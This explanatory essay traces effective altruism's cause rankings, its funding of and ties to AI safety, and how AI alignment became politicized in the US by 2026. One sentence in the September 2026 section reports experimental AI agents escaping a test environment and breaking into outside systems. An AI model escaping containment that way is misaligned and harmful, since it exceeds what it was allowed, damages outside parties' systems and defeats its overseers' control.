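# Effective altruism and the politics of AI alignment: how contested causes affect political opposition

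## Effective altruism, its causes and the place of AI alignment among them

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where a given amount of effort or money does the most good. The movement helped build and fund AI alignment, the field of research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It also backs causes that many people reject or find strange. This combination has become a political issue in the United States. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name while resisting AI regulation.

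The movement goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. They treated charity as something close to a calculation, asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's own organizations, now defines effective altruism more broadly as using compassion, evidence and reason "to find the most effective ways to help others". Shultz (2026) quotes this definition in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, to be fair to the movement before criticizing it.

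Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that effective altruism is both a set of ideas and a network of people who take those ideas seriously. A person can easily be connected to one without the other. A donor who buys mosquito nets on the advice of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, may never have met another effective altruist, and a researcher who came to AI through the movement may now prefer not to mention it.

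### How the movement ranks causes

Effective altruists compare whole problems, which they call cause areas, before they compare charities. Coefficient Giving (2025), the wealthiest grantmaker associated with the movement, uses three criteria. Importance, which others call scale, is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts. The less others spend, the more good the next dollar should do. Tractability is how much progress additional funding can buy.

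Lead poisoning scores well on scale, neglectedness and tractability. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, yet until 2024 it drew only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. In Bangladesh, researchers found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30% after the food regulator acted against lead in turmeric.

A common way to combine the criteria is to multiply them:

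$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The factors on the right stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. On the figures above, an extra million dollars would have raised yearly spending on lead by 7 to 10%, and spending on malaria by less than 0.1%. Neglectedness gives more weight to problems that few people already work on, so the method tends to lead its users toward causes without a political constituency.

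Effective altruism focuses mainly on three groups of causes. Global health and poverty came first and remains a large part of the movement. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell, most of them young children. The second group is farm animal welfare, where the work is largely campaigns pressing companies to improve conditions in their supply chains. The third is catastrophic risk, chiefly from engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

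### Why AI came to rank so high

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behavior rule by rule, so what a system learns to pursue may differ from what they wanted. Alignment researchers try to eliminate such differences and detect any that remain. The wider field of AI safety also includes policies meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Many effective altruists entered the field because they believe a very capable system that does not follow human instructions or values could destroy humanity.

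Effective altruism turned to AI alignment after its leading members, by Justen's account, came to give more moral weight to animals and to people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that the long-run future matters enormously. Extinction would prevent every future life, so on this view even a modest reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. By about 2019 the movement's leading thinkers regarded uncontrolled AI as the most pressing extinction risk of the coming century. Ord set out this judgment in his book *The Precipice*, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours built it into its advice.

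The neglectedness argument rests on market incentives. Companies benefit immediately from more capable AI, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on others, so Coefficient Giving expects the market to underinvest in safety. The argument for tractability is the weakest, because nobody can measure a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe the way researchers can measure lead in blood. For goals of that kind, grantmakers rely on judgment and intermediate targets.

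The case for AI safety does not strictly depend on longtermism. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years has enough reason to worry about people alive today. Members of the movement are divided on whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Their average agreement with that claim fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while their rating of AI risk rose. Those who accept the claim still tend to rank AI higher than others do.

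### The members and their priorities

The research organization Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey every year or two. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men and 75% were white. Their average age was 32.4. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. A quarter were vegan and a fifth vegetarian. Politically, 70% leaned left, 11.9% placed themselves in the center, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Forlini calls the movement a textbook political target for Trump because of this profile. Left-leaning respondents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about fifteen to one, which an opponent could use against the movement.

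The survey covers only people who chose to answer it, and nobody knows the movement's actual composition. Less committed members probably answer less often. The number of respondents also fell by roughly 40% from 2022, so small changes between the two years could reflect who stopped answering.

Rethink Priorities published the members' ranking of causes in February 2026. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, puts the number of respondents behind it at roughly 1,850. They rated how much of the available resources each cause should get:

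| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Climate change got less support than one would expect from such a left-leaning group, with 35% calling it a top or near-top priority and 38% saying they would give it only some resources or none. So the members' politics do not predict very well which causes they favor.

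Commitment to the movement predicts which causes respondents favor. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, a category that includes catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term help. The people most likely to run an organization or speak at a conference are therefore more focused on the long term than the membership as a whole.

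Olvera complains that outsiders judge the movement by its loudest minority, and says that many members, even in AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. The survey supports only part of this, because it shows that concern about AI is clearly not a minority position. But a person can make AI a top priority while thinking catastrophe unlikely, since a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh likelier, smaller harms. Respondents on the whole said they were comfortable backing low-probability, high-impact work.

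### Shared donors and shared people

Much of the movement's money comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which chose most of their grants, began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its employees acted mainly as "outsourced staff" for the foundation (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining that it now worked with many donors and was often confused with other organizations.

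By then Open Philanthropy had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself among the recipients. Open Philanthropy was slow to take up AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of an early AI safety institute in 2012, and the organization started funding the field only in 2015. Justen counts more than $530 million in AI grants since Open Philanthropy made AI an official focus in 2016, about an eighth of the total. Global health gets far more. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new money that brings the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years.

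AI safety is a modest part of what Moskovitz and Tuna give, but Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. One of those nonprofits, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) expects the next wave of such money to depend on AI companies' stock-market listings.

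People also connect the movement to those companies. Effective altruists work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the ties to Anthropic are the closest. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, recalls sharing a car with its future chief executive, Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, and talking about which charities could do the most good. It also reports that the seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's listing in November 2026.

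Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, the year it was founded. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Karnofsky, who is married to the Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Justen, who lists these ties, works for an organization that Coefficient Giving funds. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects to these ties. Dario Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days.

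### FTX and the retreat from the name

Many others besides Amodei keep their distance from effective altruism, largely because of Sam Bankman-Fried. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a celebrated effective altruist. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account, traces his connection with the movement to a lunch with MacAskill in 2012. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The movement lost a major source of money and a good part of its reputation.

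Matt Reardon, who worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in 2026 that the movement was already becoming more professional and converging on AI as the most important problem, and that the collapse of FTX sped up both changes. An organization that needs an accountant does not need one who accepts a whole moral philosophy, so groups began to recruit for AI safety alone, without expecting a giving pledge or veganism. Some also feared that the movement's odder subgroups would damage the reputation of everyone near them. In Reardon's account, the collapse turned a separate and respectable AI safety field from an experiment into the only refuge.

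Many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. The evidence is testimony and institutional change rather than a count, but it is consistent. 80,000 Hours has made AI its strategic focus. At universities, AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups, and some local groups have taken neutral names while keeping the same causes.

In a 2025 essay, MacAskill wrote that some members regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that had done its work by spotting AI early, while others wanted to return to global health and animals. He proposed instead that the movement help society through the arrival of AI that matches human abilities, adding causes such as the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power among a few people and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of members should work outside the classic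 causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

He also wanted members to openly embrace the name again. He argued that leaders had worried too much about the brand since FTX and had gained little from it. In his view, the movement would be controversial whatever it did, so a little more controversy would do it little harm. That may be right for effective altruism, whose reputation is largely set, but it does not follow for an AI safety group that has so far avoided being associated with the movement and could still become so.

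Other members regret the shift for different reasons. Some fear that organizations which take up safer, more conventional questions to gain influence will forget why they wanted it. One of them says they have more than once met a graduate of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. Another member, who does not work on AI, said in reply to Reardon that they still held the same values, but that people at conferences could rarely help them, fewer grants were suitable, and friendships were harder to form.

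That member also said that funding for other causes had dried up. Another reader replied that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million already planned for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and that the donations moved by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had grown from $25 million in 2022 to $140 million in 2024. The member admitted to overstating the point, and the later commitment of $4.5 billion suggests this was right, at least for global health. The complaint about the community is harder to answer with grant totals, because more money for malaria does not give someone outside AI more colleagues to talk to at a conference.

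## What makes a cause contested, politicized or polarized

People call both wild animal suffering and climate change controversial, but the two have little in common politically. A few philosophers and effective altruists argue about whether humans should reduce the suffering of animals in nature, and most voters have never heard of the idea. Republicans and Democrats have fought over climate change for decades, although scientists agree on its main cause. An AI safety group needs separate words for these situations if it wants to know how its associations might harm it.

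### Four terms

A cause is contested when informed people dispute its importance or its premises. Disagreement alone is too weak a test, because somebody disagrees with almost everything. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how the philosopher Michael Hand decided which moral questions teachers should present as open. Hand used an epistemic test, which requires both sides to hold a view that they can rationally defend. He rejected disagreement as the test because it would make the shape of the Earth a controversial question. He also rejected a political test, under which a question is controversial if the state's commitment to basic rights doesn't settle it.

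In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) rejects Hand's two main arguments for this test but keeps the test for questions on which a false belief would do serious harm. Whether people could lose control of advanced AI is presumably such a question. But the test requires someone to judge which views are defensible, and in a political fight each side tends to deny that the other's views are defensible.

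A cause is politicized when parties, officials or candidates take opposing public positions on it. It is polarized when ordinary people's opinions divide along party lines. The two often happen together, so they are easy to confuse. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) measured them separately in major US newspapers. It counted climate coverage as more politicized when it featured more political actors and fewer scientists, and as more polarized when Democrats and Republicans talked about the subject in more distinct ways. Both increased over the period. Public opinion also became more divided. In Gallup polls cited by the Breakthrough Institute, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

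Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or judge politicians. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found that political scientists increasingly rely on the concept but still define it loosely and sometimes inconsistently. According to the political science site Good Authority, pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. The answers change with the news, so a recession can lead fewer people to name immigration without changing anyone's opinion of it. The question also misses issues that people care about a lot but don't currently see as problems, such as the economy when it is doing well.

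A high importance rating is weak evidence that anyone would vote on a cause, because people can tell a pollster that something matters without giving anything up for it. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 US adults to rate the importance of a list of causes out of 10. Jacomassi reports in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that no cause averaged below 7.4. Nuclear weapons scored 8.3, the fourth-highest rating, but tied with AI risk for the lowest support for donations. Jacomassi suspects that people don't know of a useful way to donate money to prevent nuclear war.

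Each of these properties can occur without the others. A major earthquake is salient but uncontested. The human role in global warming is politicized and polarized but, by Hand's test, hardly contested. Polarization without politicization is rarer, since people often learn from politicians which side their party is on.

### Wild animals and genetic enhancement

*EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization* (Dreyfus, 2020) lists wild animal suffering, the abolition of factory farming and genetic enhancement among the controversial ideas that effective altruists discuss. Wild animal suffering is the clearest example of a cause that is contested but not politicized or polarized. People who study animal suffering disagree about how much moral weight to give creatures of different complexity, and about whether an animal's life contains more good than bad. Neither major US party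 has a position on it. Its obscurity offers little protection, though, because one hostile speech or article could introduce the idea to millions of people in its least appealing form.

Genetic enhancement means choosing or changing genes to improve traits such as health or intelligence. Some religious conservatives oppose it because it involves discarding or altering embryos, and some progressives oppose it because of the history of eugenics, so the dispute doesn't closely follow party lines. Since 2015, Congress has used spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and both parties have accepted this.

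Discussing a topic such as genetics can still be risky for individuals, even when the topic doesn't decide any election. Dreyfus describes a campaign from the left in 2020 against Steve Hsu, a scientist and blogger whose critics accused him of sympathy with the alt-right.

### Farm animals and cultivated meat

Rethink Priorities found a sizable gap between Democrats and Republicans in how they rate farm animal welfare, but the difference is one of degree. In a survey by Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology for animal welfare, 65% of Americans, including majorities of every party, said it is important for food companies to find new ways to guarantee humane treatment, while 6% disagreed.

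Faunalytics' *How U.S. Voters Respond To Candidates Making Farmed Animal Policy Proposals* asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates who each made one of eight food policy proposals and also differed in other ways. It estimated how much each proposal changed a candidate's share of the vote. Candidates who wanted stronger welfare rules for factory farms did 10.3 percentage points better than candidates who proposed no change. They won 70.4% of the vote among liberals, 58.3% among moderates and 55.0% among conservatives, although the conservative result was only marginally significant. Participants did not hear opponents argue that the rules would raise food prices, a message Faunalytics wants to test next.

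Officials do fight over such rules. The federal government is suing California over its ban on eggs from hens kept in cruel conditions, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*. A judge refused to dismiss the case but let California appeal on whether the federal government has standing to bring it.

Politicians have gone much further against cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells and which many animal advocates hope will replace factory farming. US regulators first allowed its sale in June 2023. Two California companies got permission to sell chicken, and two expensive restaurants briefly served it (Fortune, 2024). Less than a year later, Florida banned it. Governor Ron DeSantis presented the ban as a defense against "the global elite's plan", which he blamed on the World Economic Forum (Florida governor's office, *Governor DeSantis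 Signs Legislation to Keep Lab-Grown Meat Out of Florida*, 2024). Confino (2024), in *Lab-grown red meat for the base*, called the product a new culture-war scapegoat for Republican governors.

The ranchers had a commercial reason to back the bans. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the heads of the state cattlemen's associations stood beside the governors of Florida and Alabama at the signings. One person the paper interviewed thought the meat industry wanted to avoid losing sales to alternatives, as dairy had when plant-based products reached 15% of milk sales.

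*Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* (Stone, Christopherson and Whitest) lists bans on cell-cultured meat in Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas as of April 2026. It also lists a five-year ban in South Dakota that took effect in July, and one in Louisiana that will take effect only if the US Supreme Court finds such bans constitutional. The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a refusal to suspend Florida's ban while the producer Upside Foods sues, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*.

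The dispute over cultivated meat is only partly a fight between the parties, though DeSantis's speech makes it look like one. Jon Tester, then a Democratic senator from Montana, joined a Republican colleague in proposing to keep cultivated meat out of school lunches. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* reports that Mississippi's legislature unanimously passed a ban with penalties of up to three months in jail. Picon, a reporter for E&E News, describes a small group of House Republicans who support cultivated meat because they think it could benefit jobs, supply chains and national security.

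Public opinion is similarly mixed. Drovers' *Legislation Restricting Sales of Lab-Grown Meat Has Strong Bipartisan Support* reports a poll in which 62% of Republicans, 55% of independents and 56% of Democrats favored restricting sales. Yet Morning Consult's *Lab-Grown Meat Faces a Culture Clash on the Road to Mainstream Success* found in mid-2024 that Democrats viewed the product much more favorably than Republicans or independents did.

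In the Faunalytics experiment, candidates who wanted to ban the product averaged 53.8% of the vote, and candidates who wanted to fund it averaged 45.1%. Among conservatives, the ban was the most popular of all eight proposals. Across the whole electorate, only the welfare rules clearly beat proposing nothing. The most likely explanation is that many people in both parties dislike the idea of the product, and that Republican politicians have made more use of this dislike than Democrats have.

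Conservatives would somewhat reward a candidate for protecting animals on factory farms, but they strongly prefer banning a technology that could keep animals off farms altogether. Faunalytics suggests that people are more comfortable with better standards for food they know than with an unfamiliar product they might end up eating. If that's right, people react more to the remedy than to the cause, which matters for predicting which causes will become toxic.

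### Foreign health aid before and after 2025

Both major US parties supported health aid to poor countries for most of two decades. President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, the US program against HIV/AIDS abroad, in 2003, and Congress renewed it several times. The agreement was already weakening in 2023, when some House Republicans held up a renewal because they believed money was going to groups that promote abortion. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, the agency that delivered most of that aid. The same month, Congress canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid with no Democratic votes. Republican senators had first insisted on dropping a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, so some of the agreement survived.

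Public opinion moved much less. Rethink Priorities surveyed people about global health and development in the summer of 2024 and again between February and April 2025, while the cuts were under way. Republicans' average rating of its importance fell by 0.25 points out of 10 and independents' by 0.11. Jacomassi notes that the overall decline was the largest for any cause but was not statistically significant. The gap between the parties was sizable in both surveys, so the cause was already somewhat polarized before the biggest political fight over it. A few months of that fight had at most a small effect on people's answers.

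People's ratings of global health as a good cause also don't reliably predict how they feel about funding it through taxes. Someone can admire a charity that distributes mosquito nets and still want the government to spend tax money at home. Effective altruists mostly direct private donations, which elections can't cancel. But private donors can't easily replace a government program, and a cause that depends on public money will be exposed to politics even if it is popular.

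### AI alignment in 2020 and in 2026

In 2020, AI alignment looked politically much like wild animal suffering. Informed people disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous, and few others had a view. Dreyfus described the discussion at the time as nonpartisan and doubted it would stay that way.

AI risk was politicized by 2026. Forlini reported that Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name while resisting AI regulation. It is much less clear that the issue was polarized. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, support for work on AI risk was about the same across the parties, as was support for cancer research.

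The table compares the causes. Its salience entries are rough judgments, because pollsters seldom ask voters to weigh most of these causes against the economy or health care.

| Cause | Contested | Politicized | Polarized | Salient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wild animal suffering | Yes | No | No | No |
| Genetic enhancement | Yes | A little | Not clearly | No |
| Farm animal welfare | Partly | Somewhat | In degree | Low |
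| Cultivated meat | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low |
| Foreign health aid, 2024 | Partly | A little | In degree | Low |
| Foreign health aid, after the 2025 cuts | Partly | Yes | In degree | Somewhat higher |
| AI alignment, 2020 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI alignment, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not as of early 2025 | Rising |

### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus published the essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It is an early attempt to work out how American politics could affect the movement, and its predictions can now be checked.

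Dreyfus saw no good reason to put the chance that polarization would get much worse at less than about 10%, and thought that was high enough to justify asking what would follow. Dreyfus cited Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who saw "very strong" conflict between Republicans and Democrats rose from 48% in 2012 to 71%. One commenter distinguished this kind of conflict from people's views becoming more extreme. Americans may hold about the same range of opinions on taxes or abortion as before, but each party now contains less of that range, and its members dislike the other party more. The commenter therefore worried more about conflict between the parties than about their policies.

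Dreyfus then argued that effective altruists are unusually exposed because they look for the most important causes, whether or not those causes are popular, and so end up discussing ideas that others find offensive. A movement that only raised money for hospitals wouldn't have this problem.

The next premise is that when politics becomes bitter enough, people lose jobs or friends for saying the wrong thing, or even for staying silent. Dreyfus gave the example of a data analyst whose employer fired him for citing research on whether riots work. Under such pressure to conform, researchers would avoid some questions and slant their answers to others. Dreyfus cited Lysenkoism as a historical warning. The Soviet state imposed this false theory of heredity on its biologists, with disastrous effects on harvests.

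Dreyfus suggested that one party could adopt concern about AI while the other routinely doubted the risk. This had happened with climate change and, to some extent, with COVID-19, even though pandemics had rarely been partisan before. Dreyfus concluded that effective altruists should study the danger while they could still think about it calmly, set norms to protect open discussion, and be ready to move abroad, perhaps to Japan.

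This last suggestion followed from Dreyfus's choice of the Chinese Cultural Revolution as the closest parallel. Several commenters thought McCarthyism, the American hunt for communists in the 1950s, was a better comparison, because the Cultural Revolution took place in a dictatorship and killed huge numbers of people. One added that looking only at past crises that got worse makes a bad outcome seem more likely than it is.

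A party can adopt a position on AI in a fairly ordinary political climate, because a company lobbies for it or a candidate finds it useful. The weakness of the Cultural Revolution comparison therefore counts against the predictions about censorship much more than against the prediction about AI.

### The objections and the reply

One commenter rejected the whole concern, arguing that sensible people of any politics would agree that the movement's work for humans and animals was good, or at worst neutral, and would dispute only whether it was the best way to do good. The commenter thought AI alignment was too hard to follow for most people to have an opinion beyond a vague feeling about technology companies. The commenter also thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to suppress research on animal minds, and pointed out that a general rise in polarization was not evidence of how polarization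 affects effective altruism.

Another commenter, who was unsure which side was right, replied that clear evidence of harm would appear only once the harm had begun, when it might be much harder to stop. Someone could keep making the same objection until then. The commenter also gave the counterargument that Dreyfus's analogies were weak even as analogies, and that writing about the culture war might attract culture-war attention to the movement.

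The reply is sound but incomplete. Without some reason to think this particular disaster likely, it would justify preparing for almost any imaginable one. One commenter asked for such a reason. Climate change and COVID-19 became partisan, but the risks from earthquakes, asteroids, floods and cyclones did not, so why should AI resemble the first two? The commenter suggested that the involvement of large companies might explain the difference, and asked for more examples.

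Protecting people from an asteroid takes nothing away from any organized group. Cutting carbon emissions threatens oil companies, cultivated meat threatens ranchers, and AI regulation threatens some of the richest companies in the world. Foreign aid doesn't fit this pattern well, because no industry gained much from closing USAID. One party had long wanted to cut government spending, and aid was part of it. A cause seems to be at risk of becoming politicized when its remedy requires government money or government power over someone's business. AI alignment research can be done without either, but many alignment researchers support policies that require one or the other.

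### Which predictions held

Dreyfus was right that AI alignment wouldn't remain nonpartisan among politicians. The comparison with climate change has been less accurate so far, since ordinary Republicans and Democrats still rated AI risk about equally in early 2025. Climate opinion took years to split as far as it did, so opinion on AI risk could still split too.

The objection that people would find the movement's work good or neutral was fairly accurate about the public but a poor forecast of politics. Americans rated every cause in the 2025 survey highly, including those that effective altruists favor, but officials still closed the main US aid agency. The commenter had reasoned from what sensible people believe, but officials decided what happened to foreign aid, and they didn't need the public to turn against global health first. The point about obscurity was true in 2020 but would not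 stay true, because AI itself was going to make people pay attention.

The commenter was closer to right about animal research. Politicians targeted cultivated meat as a product and mostly did not restrict the research. According to Stone and colleagues, Alabama's ban explicitly permits research by universities and government bodies, and Louisiana's pending ban protects research at the state's universities. South Dakota bars state funding for cultivated meat research but exempts its public universities.

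Dreyfus was most wrong about where the pressure would come from. Most of the essay's examples involve the left, which Dreyfus thought controlled the universities and the mainstream media. Dreyfus feared that the left would attack effective altruism as too white and too indifferent to social justice, and that the movement's leaders would fund ineffective causes to make up for it. Dreyfus's main worry about the right was that Donald Trump would lose the 2020 election and refuse to concede. A reader predicted that this would be "just another failed prediction". Trump did refuse, and after he returned to office, his administration cut foreign aid and attacked effective altruists over AI.

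Dreyfus had briefly allowed for something like this, writing that the left and right would probably swap roles on free speech if the right gained control of the institutions that shape debate. That general rule has held up better than the examples. In October 2025, Stein-Perlman, in *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, advised people who might work in a Republican administration to think before donating to Democrats. The advice suggests that some people in the movement now adjust their behavior to avoid offending the right. It is much harder to find out whether anyone has also changed their research, since a researcher who quietly drops a topic leaves no record of it.

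## How hostility to one cause is carried over to AI safety

In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, published a paper on how people might use doubts about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) for political ends. He called skepticism politicized when someone expresses it in public for a purpose other than understanding the question better, such as avoiding regulation. The same person can have both honest doubts and a political motive, so the two are hard to tell apart.

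Baum's main precedent was the tobacco strategy. Since the 1950s, companies with risky but profitable products, along with ideological opponents of regulation, have promoted the idea that the science is too unsettled to justify new rules, first about cigarettes and later about fossil fuels. Baum expected the strategy to work even better for superintelligence, because nobody could test a technology that didn't exist yet and many of the experts best placed to judge the danger worked for companies that regulation would restrict. Some of those companies also had a lot of influence over what people read online.

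Baum found only hints of this in 2018. Skeptics weren't buying advertisements, and they mostly didn't attack the scholars they disagreed with. One skeptic published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, and then apologized. Baum also acknowledged that the skeptics might be right.

By 2026 the opponents of AI regulation included President Trump, who called the danger a hoax. But many of his allies focused on attacking the people who warned of it and their beliefs about subjects other than AI. Baum had mentioned character attacks only in passing.

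### From a shared donor to a rejected policy

These attacks usually start from a real connection. A critic finds that an AI safety group shares a donor, an employer or a philosophy with effective altruism, and gives everyone with such a connection a collective name. Listeners can then treat many people as a single actor, even though those people disagree about a great deal. The critic cites the least popular view held by anyone in the network, and points out that the network supports some AI policy. The critic seldom has to say that the policy is bad too, because the audience can draw that conclusion itself.

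In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, objected to proposals to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is an obvious candidate for that job. The group called METR Anthropic's favored evaluator and counted it as part of a "blob" of companies, donors, researchers and journalists. It also said that METR's chief executive had advocated "fringe ideological positions like open borders". An opinion about immigration has no bearing on whether METR ran a test correctly, but mentioning it could affect how readers who had never heard of METR judge the organization.

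Opponents can carry hostility to one cause over to AI safety because most people cannot check claims about AI themselves. They have to consider who is making the claim and whether that person seems sensible, as they would with a doctor or a mechanic.

In 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had made a version of this argument based on money alone. Fortune (2025) reported his charge that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped the American debate. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy's side replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing the risks. The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's claim, since the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect attitudes to AI.

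### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two of the officials who attacked effective altruism by name had a separate quarrel with Anthropic. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked to exclude the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Dario Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits domestic surveillance.

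After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X on February 27, 2026, that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. In the post, which an EA Forum user copied out in *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while trying to force the military to submit. Hegseth was writing about a contract, more than six months before the Pentagon's September statements, but Forlini quotes the two together, which makes them look like part of the same campaign.

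In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal and baseless (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In late September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel supply chain risk designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

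Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had helped lead the negotiations. By September 10 he had moved about 90% of the department's classified AI work away from Anthropic and was publicly arguing that the Washington court was the one that mattered. When he called effective altruism dangerous a few days later, he was criticizing a philosophy that his department associated with its opponent in court. He was therefore not a neutral judge, although he may have been right.

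### September 2026

Interest in AI risk had grown over the summer. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports his warning that people inside the industry think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Constantin shortened this to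 a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030, omitting that Coxon was reporting what insiders believe. Headlines called Coxon an Anthropic researcher, but he had already left and was accusing the company.

Two safety researchers still at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) reported an immediate, bipartisan political response. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

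Michael answered at a defense conference on September 10. He described a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment, data centers and human extinction that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market and cooperation between companies and the government could limit the harms. People may find that too optimistic, but it at least responds to what Coxon said.

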